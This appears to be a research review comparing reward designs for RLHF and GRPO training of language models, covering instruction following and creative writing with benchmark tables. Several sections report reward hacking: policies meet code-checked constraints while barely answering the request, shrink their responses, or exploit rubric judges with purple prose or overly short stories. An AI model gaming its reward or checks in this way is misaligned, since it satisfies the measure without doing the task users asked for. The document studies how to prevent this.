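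*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, the last of which was RLHF. The team kept instruction-following prompts out of the RLHF stage because their reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2, could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. When they tried the varied prompts of HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly and instruction following got worse. The final run used about 76,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset with much shorter responses. During RLHF, the Arena-Hard creative-writing score rose from 38.6 to 53.0, while the IFBench score barely changed (80.0 to 80.7).

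Preference training therefore doesn't have to damage instruction following. The choice of prompts may not be the only reason, though, because Amazon stopped after about 30 steps, while Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF ran for around 800. Leaving out difficult prompts only preserves instruction following. To improve it, developers need a reward that depends on whether responses meet the prompt's requirements.

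### Checklist feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* bases its reward on a weighted checklist for each prompt. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the checklist after reading sample responses, then grades two responses from the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on every item. If code can test an item exactly, the item's score is the average of the larger model's grade and the program's. The response with the higher weighted average is used as the preferred response in DPO training.

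The judge and the programs detect different mistakes. One prompt was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One response was correct, and the other mixed Spanish with nonsense in several scripts. The program passed both, and the 72B model without a checklist scored both 100. With the checklist, the same model scored the correct response 95.2 and the other 0.

The researchers compared reward models by changing the scorer while keeping the same prompts and DPO method. They tested two scalar reward models, Skywork (27B) and ArmoRM (8B), and two ways of using the 72B model without a checklist. In one, the model gave a single overall score. In the other, based on the UltraFeedback method, it rated four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

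In the table, the InFoBench score is the share of requirements that the responses met, and the FollowBench score is the share of responses that met every requirement. Both benchmarks include requirements that code can't check. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and the Arena-Hard scores are style-controlled.

| Scorer | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
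|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 42.8 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 | 50.3 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 72B judge, four qualities | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 38.7 | 47.9 |
| 72B judge, overall score | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 | 44.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist and code | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 | 48.4 |

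(The FollowBench score of 72.6 for the four-quality judge may be a mistake, because the scores for its five difficulty levels average 70.1.)

The checklist was the only reward that did not cause a loss on any benchmark. But training with Skywork produced the best policy on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and ArmoRM and the four-quality judge also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval. The paper's title therefore holds for explicit requirements but is too broad to hold for chat.

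Skywork's policy lost 4.5 points on IFEval under strict scoring but gained 0.8 under loose scoring, which forgives polite openings and markdown. Much of the strict loss therefore probably came from this kind of formatting and phrasing rather than from ignoring the requirements. The checklist reward raised IFEval scores by only 0.1 points under strict scoring and 2.3 under loose scoring, and the researchers say that slight differences on this benchmark are probably noise.

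FollowBench provides better evidence. The share of responses that met every requirement rose from 54.4% to 61.8% on its hardest level, but only from 87.4% to 88.6% on its easiest. The most controlled comparison is with the 72B judge's overall score, because the model and the number of samples are the same. Adding the checklist and code raised the trained policy's score by 5 points on FollowBench and 8 on InFoBench.

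The programs explain only part of this improvement. Without them, the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the policy trained on overall scores. With the programs but no judge, it scored 73.6. The largest gain was on "content" constraints, which limit what an answer may cover. But the results for individual constraint types are hard to interpret, because removing the programs raised the score on format constraints, which programs should check best, from 64.0 to 68.7.

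How the checklist is written also affects instruction following. When the 72B model wrote it from the instruction alone, without any responses, the policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3, and its loose IFEval score fell slightly below the starting policy's. Grading took 92 hours on eight GPUs with 25 samples per item and 40 hours with five. With five samples, the policy did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistently on FollowBench.

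### Code checks alone

A reward based only on code checks gives full marks to a response that meets the constraints and ignores the request.

Training on code checks alone can make a model meet more constraints but answer requests less well. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with only code checks as the reward to train three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them both with and without reasoning. They scored each policy on how often it met IFBench's constraints and on how well it answered the underlying request, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10. On average, the constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 and the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

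*LIFT* (2026) tracked a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-7B. Over 390 GRPO steps, the median response shrank from 114 words to 18. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

The conflict between meeting constraints and answering well also exists in strong commercial models. When a question came with the condition that the response contain exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Without the condition, it gave a full explanation that judges rated 9.33 out of 10. Some constraints make a good answer almost impossible. Malik and colleagues removed the harshest ones from RewardBench 2, such as a rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, because meeting them lowered quality so much.

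Yoon and colleagues' remedy needs no judge. It uses the average log-probability that the starting policy π₀ gives to the response's tokens when the prompt contains only the request:

ℓ(y) = (1/T) · Σ log π₀( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Here x is the request without its constraints and T is the number of tokens in the response y. A response such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," has a low value because it is an unlikely answer to the question.

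Before training, the starting policy writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone. Their values of ℓ usually form the lower and upper ends of a target range. A new response inside the range receives its code reward plus a bonus of 0.1, as long as it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range receives only the code reward. One above it receives nothing, because the researchers found that rewarding high probability without a limit taught the policy to repeat phrases.

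With this reward, the average constraint score rose to 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.6. The policies gained less than half as much on constraints as with code checks alone, but they kept answering the requests. They also beat their starting policies in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks that grade responses against rubrics, while the policies trained on code checks alone did so in 14.

### Code checks combined with a reward model

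In Nemotron-Cascade, an instruction-following stage comes after RLHF. Wang and colleagues first tried using only code checks as the reward and found that Arena-Hard scores fell. For the policies that always reason before responding, they therefore added the reward model from the RLHF stage:

r = 1 + σ( (s − mean) / std ) if the response passes the code check, and r = 0 if it fails

Here s is the reward model's score, and the mean and standard deviation come from all responses in the group. Every response that passes earns between 1 and 2, so the reward model's score determines how these responses rank but can't make up for a failure.

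The table shows the 8B and 14B reasoning policies after each stage:

| Policy and stage | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before RLHF | 66.3 | 23.2 | 71.7 |
| 8B, after RLHF | 45.5 | 23.9 | 89.9 |
| 8B, after instruction-following training | 83.3 | 42.1 | 86.3 |
| 14B, before RLHF | 69.8 | 24.3 | 76.9 |
| 14B, after RLHF | 56.2 | 25.6 | 93.1 |
| 14B, after instruction-following training | 81.3 | 40.4 | 90.2 |

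The 8B policy gained 37.8 points on IFEval in the last stage, but 20.8 of them only made up for the loss during RLHF, leaving a net gain of 17 points over the policy before RLHF. Part of this gain comes from training on prompts that used IFEval's own types of constraint. The 18-point rise on IFBench is better evidence of a general skill, since its constraints are less like those in the training prompts. The Arena-Hard score fell by 3.6 points, so the combined reward kept most of the chat gain from RLHF.

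It is unclear how much the reward model contributed, because Wang and colleagues don't give scores for a policy trained with code checks alone. For an 8B policy that can respond with or without reasoning, they didn't use the combined reward. They protected chat quality by running the instruction-following stage only with reasoning switched off. The policy's IFEval score rose from 50.1 to 90.4, while Arena-Hard fell by only 2.1 points.

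The order of the stages may also matter. Wang and colleagues got much worse results with this policy when they put instruction-following training before RLHF. Amazon used that order without any visible loss on IFBench, but its RLHF stage was much shorter and left out instruction-following prompts. A model can score high on both kinds of benchmark. The successor model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 82.9 on IFBench and 88.2 on Arena-Hard v2.0's hard prompts.

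### A rubric, an overall score and code

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* prepares its reward from the prompt alone, before the policy writes anything. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric, and a Qwen model turns explicit limits, such as a word count or a required phrase, into programs. During training, a judge marks each rubric criterion as met, partly met or not met (1, 0.5 or 0). It also gives the whole response a score from 0 to 10, which the method divides by 10. The reward is

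R = (rubric + code + α · overall) / (2 + α)

where "code" is the share of programs that the response passes. If a prompt has no such limits, the code term drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. The weight α falls from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. The researchers reasoned that the overall score would separate responses well at first but less well later, when all of them are reasonably good.

Training with the full reward improved all four policies on all five benchmarks:

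| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2.0 | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1 → 69.2 | 13.4 → 21.3 | 2.7 → 4.1 | 37.8 → 44.9 | 50.4 → 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 → 86.5 | 29.4 → 35.9 | 14.7 → 22.0 | 59.4 → 79.8 | 70.0 → 76.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83.5 → 89.8 | 50.8 → 57.3 | 28.3 → 47.8 | 80.4 → 83.3 | 76.3 → 81.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 → 87.5 | 35.9 → 39.3 | 30.6 → 38.5 | 77.3 → 82.6 | 74.4 → 79.2 |

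To find out which parts mattered, the researchers retrained the DeepSeek policy with only some of them, and once with the Llama version of Skywork V2. They tested these policies on IFEval, IFBench and WritingBench but not on Arena-Hard or Creative Writing v3.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
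| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The policy trained with Skywork scored almost as high on WritingBench as the one trained with the full reward, but 13 points lower on IFEval. The gap was smaller on IFBench, where the scores were 17.9 with Skywork, 18.9 with the rubric, 19.3 with the rubric and the overall score, and 21.3 when code was added.

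The rubric added almost nothing to the IFEval gain from the overall score alone. In the checklist experiments, by contrast, a judge's overall score lowered IFEval. The judge here is a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and may detect broken requirements without a list. Adding code checks to the reward raised IFEval by another 3.5 points, far more than the standard deviation of 0.3 points across three runs. The code checks also made the reward more reliable. The researchers scored 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times, and the top-ranked response passed all the code checks 48.0% of the time without the code term and 69.5% with it.

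Rubric rewards don't guarantee better instruction following. Rubicon-Preview, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained with rubric rewards, scored 8.6 points higher than the starting model on Arena-Hard but 2.7 points lower on IFEval. Its training data also differed, so the rubrics may not have caused these changes.

### Rewarding only complete success

Amazon's recipe includes a separate instruction-following stage, in which a response earns a reward only if it meets every criterion. About 14,000 prompts have two to six constraints that code can check. Another 13,000 are conversations, averaging six turns, in which a model playing the user revises earlier instructions and adds distractions. An LLM judge checks the criteria that code can't, such as whether a restaurant suggestion takes into account an allergy mentioned several turns earlier.

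After 90 GRPO steps, scores had risen from 90.5 to 94.5 on IFEval, from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations. On the benchmark from *AdvancedIF* (2025), which grades each response against a rubric for its prompt, the score rose from 45.5 to 62.9. Chang and colleagues didn't train a policy with partial credit for comparison, so the new data may have contributed as much to these gains as the strict reward.

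When the reward included optional criteria, for a total of about ten per prompt, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses that tried to cover everything. With only necessary criteria, its final responses became shorter, because extra text could break a constraint and never earned any reward.

### Two responses under five rewards

Suppose a prompt asks for an email apologizing to a customer for a late delivery. The email must have at most 80 words, include the order number 4417 and avoid blaming the courier. Code can check the first two requirements but not the third. Response A is warm and persuasive but is 110 words long. Response B is plainer and meets all three requirements. The last column shows a version of B that blames the courier. The grades are invented for illustration.

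| Reward | A, too long | B, meets all three | B, blaming the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Checklist with judge and code | 82.5 | 90 | 68.75 |
| Rubric, code and overall score | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Code check, then reward model | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| All criteria or nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scalar reward model scores response A higher than response B because of A's tone. The checklist has four equally weighted items, one for each of the three requirements and one for how well the response suits the request. On length, the judge miscounts and gives A 80, but the program gives it 0, so A gets the average, 40. A scores 100, 95 and 95 on the other items, for an overall score of 82.5. B scores 95, 100, 90 and 75 on the four items and wins with an overall score of 90. If only the judge had graded length, A would have scored 92.5 overall and won.

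For the third reward, suppose the rubric covers blame and sincerity. A scores 1 on the rubric, 0.5 on code and 0.9 overall, while B scores 0.75, 1 and 0.7. With α at 1, A's charm, which raises its overall score, almost makes up for its length, which lowers its code score. Such a small gap would hardly change the policy because this method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. When α reaches 0, the gap widens, with B at 0.875 and A at 0.75.

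B clearly wins under Nemotron-Cascade's reward, but the version that blames the courier also scores higher than A. That version passes both code checks, so its reward is at least 1, however low the reward model's score. The all-or-nothing reward avoids this mistake if its judge detects the blame, but A and the blaming version then both get 0, so the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

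## Which rewards improve creative writing?

General preference models are an unreliable reward for creative writing. Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama policy scored higher on Creative Writing v3 after training against Skywork V1, but lower after training against ArmoRM. Other developers have built rewards specifically for writing, and some have tested them by training copies of the same policy with different rewards. Most of these tests also changed something else, such as the algorithm or the amount of training data.

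### Pairwise judges and scalar reward models

*UniCreative* (2026) makes the usual case for pairwise judges. Creative writing has no correct answer, so comparing two pieces should be more reliable than scoring one alone. A judge that writes criteria for each request should also be less likely to favor a piece just because it is longer.

Jia and colleagues compared the two designs on Chinese writing tasks. They started with the raw text predictor Qwen3-32B-Base and an in-house model already fine-tuned for writing. They trained each with GRPO against a scalar reward model, and separately with the random-reference method against their pairwise judge. The tests were WritingBench and a set of 211 requests of their own, for which a separate scalar reward model, trained on human preferences for that set, scored the responses.

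| Starting model and reward | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model, no training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Raw model, scalar | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Raw model, pairwise | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model, no further training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, pairwise | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests rank the rewards differently, and WritingBench is the less credible of the two. The raw model's responses began to degenerate into gibberish during training against the scalar reward, yet the resulting policy has the highest WritingBench score in the table. Its responses were also 45% longer than those of its pairwise counterpart. About 22% of their text explained how well the response met the request, compared with less than 5% for the pairwise policy.

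Readers compared the two policies trained from the fine-tuned model on 166 requests. They preferred the pairwise policy 28 times and the scalar one 18 times, and called 120 pairs equal. If neither policy were better, a split at least this uneven among the 46 decided pairs would occur about 18% of the time (a sign test), so the result doesn't show which reward is better. Any difference is probably small, since the pairwise policy won 53% of comparisons when ties count as half a win, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 57%. Training itself clearly helped, since readers preferred the pairwise policy to the fine-tuned model by 47 to 13.

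The pairwise judge did at least as well as the scalar model, even though it was trained on about 10,000 comparisons instead of 200,000 and agreed less often with human writing preferences. But the algorithms also differed, and the random-reference method used with the pairwise judge prevents extreme scores from dominating an update, which may partly explain the pairwise policy's stability.

### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

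*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer preference for a pairwise judge. The task was to continue a story, given its characters, the plot so far and an outline of the next part. Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs but gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reasons. They kept the roughly 1,400 analyses in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriter whichever story came first, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. They then trained it further with GRPO on the remaining human pairs and extra pairs on which several commercial models agreed.

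The researchers started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been further trained on 30 billion tokens of story text. They trained one copy against the judge and another against a scalar reward model, using the same algorithm and settings. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred the copy trained against the judge 62.7% of the time, far more often than chance would produce.

However, the scalar reward model was a weak baseline. It agreed with the screenwriters on 54.1% of 500 test pairs, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing, while the judge agreed on 68.3%. Both had 32 billion parameters, but the judge was also trained on Gemini's explanations. The experiment shows that a model learns to write better stories from a reward that can identify them than from one that barely can, but it doesn't show whether a good scalar model would have lost by as much.

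### Fine-tuning first can reverse the result

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as New Year or the purchase of a car. To build a scalar reward model, they used language-model agents to produce 7,896 preference pairs. Some agents argued for and against each greeting, another gave a verdict, and another reviewed the verdict. Their alternative to this reward model was an LLM judge that outputs 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. They refined the judge's instructions by having a second model write bad greetings that were hard to detect and by correcting the judge's mistakes on labeled examples.

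The researchers used GRPO to train policies against each reward, with and without an earlier fine-tuning stage. The table shows the share of greetings that human evaluators found acceptable, and their average creativity rating from 1 to 3.

| Training | Common occasions | Other occasions | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% | 1.96 |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% | 2.37 |
| Judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% | 2.65 |
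| Reward model only | Did not converge | Did not converge | – |
| Fine-tuning, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% | 2.35 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% | 2.42 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge gives better results, which is true when comparing the best run with each reward. But when both policies started from the fine-tuned model, the reward model did slightly better. None of these differences in acceptability is clear. The percentages come in steps of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per score. With that many, two scores near 93% must differ by about 3 points for the difference to be clear.

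Fine-tuning the model before GRPO affected its creativity more than the choice of reward did. With the same judge, the policy scored 2.65 without fine-tuning and 2.35 with it. The judge's binary reward may be part of the reason. Before fine-tuning, the judge accepted 56.0% of the model's greetings for common occasions, so almost every GRPO group would contain both good and bad ones. After fine-tuning, it accepted 92.6%. At that rate, more than half of groups of eight would contain no rejected greeting if the verdicts were independent, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. A scalar reward model still gives different scores to acceptable greetings. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the scalar-reward run without fine-tuning may have failed only because the reward needed different settings.

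### A reward model trained on missing requirements

Ren and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 13,000 writing requests from real users, changing only the reward between runs. They evaluated the resulting models on WritingBench and on Arena-Write, which measures how often a policy's responses beat those of six strong models on 100 writing tasks.

| Reward | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
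|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 57.0 | 21.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 version | 61.2 | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge | 62.1 | 24.7% |
| Reward model trained for writing | 64.4 | 26.1% |

The judge here is the policy's own starting model. Its rewards raised the policy's WritingBench score by 5.1 points, so a policy can improve on this benchmark without a judge that writes better than it does. They also produced a slightly better policy than rewards from Skywork V2, a reward model trained on a very large collection of general preferences.

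The writing-specific reward model did best on both tests, although the gaps between rewards on Arena-Write are within the margin of error. With about 600 pairings per policy, win rates near 25% must differ by about 5 points to exceed that margin.

Ren and colleagues' reward model is "writing-specific" in a different sense from the screenwriters' judge. They made its training pairs by removing requirements, so it learned to recognize writing that fits the brief, with no examples of literary taste. Consistent with this, the policy's score rose by 11.7 points on length requirements but by 6.0 on literature and art, less than the overall gain of 7.4.

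The gain also depended heavily on the policy. With the same reward model, three policies from the Qwen2.5 family gained between 5.5 and 7.4 points, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 1.5 and Qwen3-8B only 1.3. Since the reward model is built on Qwen2.5, the smaller gains could be another case of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. Qwen3-8B also started at 74.9, which left it less room to improve.

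### Story rubrics graded by a strong model

Developers can also use a strong commercial model as the judge and put their effort into the rubric. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 1,400 prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash grading each story. Their rubric awards up to 100 points for six qualities, such as character depth and narrative arc, and subtracts up to 151 points for ten faults, such as clichés and over-explanation. A bonus can add up to 8 more points, and a further penalty can subtract up to 8. The reward is this total divided by 108, the highest possible score, with deductions for repetition and for missing the requested length.

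The researchers changed the reward after seeing how policies exploited it. Policies rewarded for the positive qualities wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a rubric item for overwrought language. Very short stories scored too well because the judge had fewer sentences to find faults in. The researchers now multiply the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, so a story a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward.

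GPT-5.4 graded the finished policies on new prompts. It used the training rubric for the first two columns and the rubrics of two EQ-Bench writing tests for the others. The last row shows the full *POLARIS* method, which adds a human-written story to each GRPO group.

| Policy | Training rubric, all lengths | Training rubric, 8,000 to 12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform | EQ-Bench Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
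| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned on human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| GRPO with a human story | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

GRPO alone produced most of the improvement. The gains carried over to rubrics the policy hadn't trained on, so it is unlikely that the policy only learned the quirks of one rubric. But Rajendhran and colleagues didn't train a policy with any other reward, so their results can't show whether the rubric works better than a trained reward model.

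Human readers also preferred the trained policy to its starting model, but by a smaller margin than the training judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Two annotators rated stories and other long pieces without knowing which model had written them. The policy won 67.5% of comparisons with its starting model, counting ties as half, and 51.2% with the larger Qwen3.5-27B. When Gemini 3 Flash compared stories for 45 prompts, its Elo ratings implied win rates of about 87% and 68%. It rated the policy's stories above its own, which counts against self-preference. A more relevant concern is that the policy had been trained for 160 steps on this judge's rewards. The difference in prompts and the readers' many ties could also explain part of the gap.

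The readers praised the policy's distinctive voice and how well it kept to the prompt. They also found plot contradictions and overly dense language, even though the rubric penalized overwrought prose. In a story about a hacker on a first date, the narrator describes meeting his date in terms of firewalls and "zero packet loss".

In a blind test of story continuations in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), readers showed an even larger preference for a policy trained with rubrics, choosing it over Qwen3.5-27B by 19 to 1. The readers were the researchers themselves. Qwen3.5-27B was also poor at matching the style of the original story, so a reward that improved only style matching might have been enough to produce this result.

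### When all the sampled stories score alike

As training goes on, a policy's stories may earn increasingly similar scores, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from except noise. Rajendhran and colleagues' remedy is to put a human-written story for the same prompt into each group, alongside five from the policy. The judge grades it in the same way, and its advantage is

A* = α · ( r* − mean ) / std

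where r* is the human story's reward. The mean and standard deviation come only from the policy's five stories, so the human story doesn't change their advantages. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps.

Suppose the policy's stories score 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, and the human story scores 0.60. Once α reaches 0.4, the human story's advantage is 0.4 × 0.10/0.028, or about 1.41, the same as that of the policy's best story. If the policy's scores were half as far apart, its best story would still have an advantage of 1.41, but the human story's would be 2.83. The human story's influence grows as the policy's scores get closer together. If the judge scores the human story below the policy's average, its advantage is negative and training makes such writing less likely.

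Adding the human story raised the training-rubric score by 2.4 points overall and by 6.4 points for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, two to three times the longest length in training. Each version was trained only once, so some of these gains may be due to chance. A model fine-tuned to imitate the same human stories did far worse than the starting model, so the stories alone were not enough.

### Rubrics that the policy can read

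*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu et al., 2026) creates a new rubric for every request and gives it to both the policy and the judge. Qwen3-32B generates 15 to 20 criteria for a request, merges them into five to eight that don't overlap, and describes what a response must do to earn each score. For new requests, a small model trained on these rubrics writes the rubric, so users don't have to write their own.

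To test this procedure, the researchers repeated the process with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single call. In both versions, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on whichever of five Qwen3-32B responses best met the rubric, then used reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. On WritingBench, which is scored from 0 to 1, the starting model scored 0.681, and fine-tuning without rubrics raised this to 0.725.

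| Training | Rubric written in one call | Rubric written in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.719 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.863 |

The staged rubrics led the one-call rubrics by 0.097 before reinforcement learning, which added 0.047 in both cases and so left the lead unchanged. The staged rubrics therefore helped by selecting better examples for fine-tuning or by giving the policy better guidance as it wrote. The table contains no evidence that they made a better reward. On literature and art, reinforcement learning added more with the one-call rubrics (0.13) than with the staged ones (0.07).

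Four human experts also preferred the trained policies to their starting models. The average expert score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4B model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8B model. The experts did not compare the two kinds of rubric. The WritingBench gain may also be partly due to the test's format, because WritingBench grades against criteria written for each prompt and Zhao and colleagues' policy receives a similar list before it writes. On HelloBench, which also covers summarization and question answering, the 4B model gained 0.059, about a third as much.

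### How often does the evaluator resemble the reward?

Only three of these studies had people compare policies trained with different rewards. In the others, the evaluation used the same rubric, judge or definition of good writing as at least one of the rewards.

| Study | What the automatic evaluation shares with a reward | People's verdict on the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The in-house evaluator is a scalar reward model | No clear difference |
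| Wei and colleagues | Both evaluators are systems that the researchers built to produce the rewards | No clear difference |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing, since people judged the stories | The judge was better than a weak scalar model |
| Ren and colleagues | An emphasis on stated requirements | Not tested |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | The rubric in one test, the judge in another | Not tested |
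| Zhao and colleagues | Criteria written for each prompt | Not tested |

An evaluator that resembles a reward doesn't always favor the policies trained with that reward. Jia and colleagues' scalar evaluator preferred the policies trained with the pairwise judge. In the greetings study, the binary judge scored the policy trained against it no higher than the one trained against the reward model; both scored 96.0% for common occasions. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash's ratings and the readers' verdicts suggests that resemblance affects the size of a gain more than which reward wins.

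### Format, data or a stronger judge?

The evidence for the judge format itself is weak. People found no clear difference in two of the three comparisons, and in the third the scalar model could hardly tell which story was better. *UniCreative*'s pairwise judge agreed with human preferences 80.7% of the time, against about 78% for the best scalar models, a gap that differences in training data could easily produce. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the reverse in the related task of rating written feedback on stories, where small scalar reward models trained by regression matched human ratings better than a group of LLM judges did. It is also unclear whether a judge for stories should reason before its verdict, because Liu and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues got conflicting results.

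The evidence is better for training the reward on data for the task. In both Ren and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' experiments, the reward trained on the most relevant data produced the best policy. Neither result isolates the effect of the data, though, because Ren and colleagues' reward model also came from the same base model as the policy, and Li and colleagues' judge also had Gemini's explanations.

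Of the three, these studies test the value of a stronger judge the least. Rajendhran and colleagues used a leading commercial model but never tried their rubric with a weaker one. Ren and colleagues got a substantial gain from a judge no stronger than the policy. Raychev and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges trained better story writers, but they measured this only with an evaluator from the same model family.

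To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train a scalar model and a pairwise judge from the same base model on the same writing comparisons, at more than one size. They would then need to use each to train a policy with the same algorithm, and have readers compare enough stories to detect a small difference. In Jia and colleagues' test, readers called 72% of pairs equal. With that many ties, a study would need about 300 requests for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result if the true win rate were 53%, and about 600 for an 80% chance.

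## Why do gains differ between creative writing and other tasks?

The reward model may contribute little to a large gain in creative writing after RLHF. In one experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it with GRPO against Skywork V1. Most of the gain came from the fine-tuning. The table shows results for the version that responds without reasoning first.

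| Benchmark | Original model | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| WildBench | −7.0 | 12.1 | 42.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32.1 | 33.5 | 45.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 5.1 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| IFBench | 23.8 | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| IFEval | 75.6 | 70.8 | 61.2 |

Fine-tuning produced 82% of the total gain on Creative Writing v3, but only 39% on WildBench and 10% on AlpacaEval 2. It also produced a third of the loss on IFEval, so the reward model can't be the only cause of that loss. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score from 71.5 to 61.6, and GRPO then left it almost unchanged at 63.0.

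The researchers also started from the raw text predictor Llama 3.1 8B and tried GRPO with and without fine-tuning:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 30.2 |
| GRPO only | 29.8 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 26.8 | 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 46.7 | 84.2 |

On AlpacaEval 2, GRPO and fine-tuning add similar amounts on their own, 28 and 25 points. On creative writing, GRPO alone adds 17 points and fine-tuning alone adds 45. A likely reason is that a base model rarely writes a good story chapter, so GRPO has few good outputs to reinforce until the model has been fine-tuned on examples.

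This explains why creative writing improves so much over the whole of post-training, but not why the same reward model then raises some scores and lowers others. Researchers have suggested several reasons but have isolated only some of them in experiments.

### The reward and the prompts

Training for chat and training for mathematics usually differ in both the reward and the prompts, so it is hard to tell which matters. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. The study used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw text predictor, on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with the correct one, or from Skywork V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored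 responses without access to the correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer, so only the reward model could score them.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
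| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

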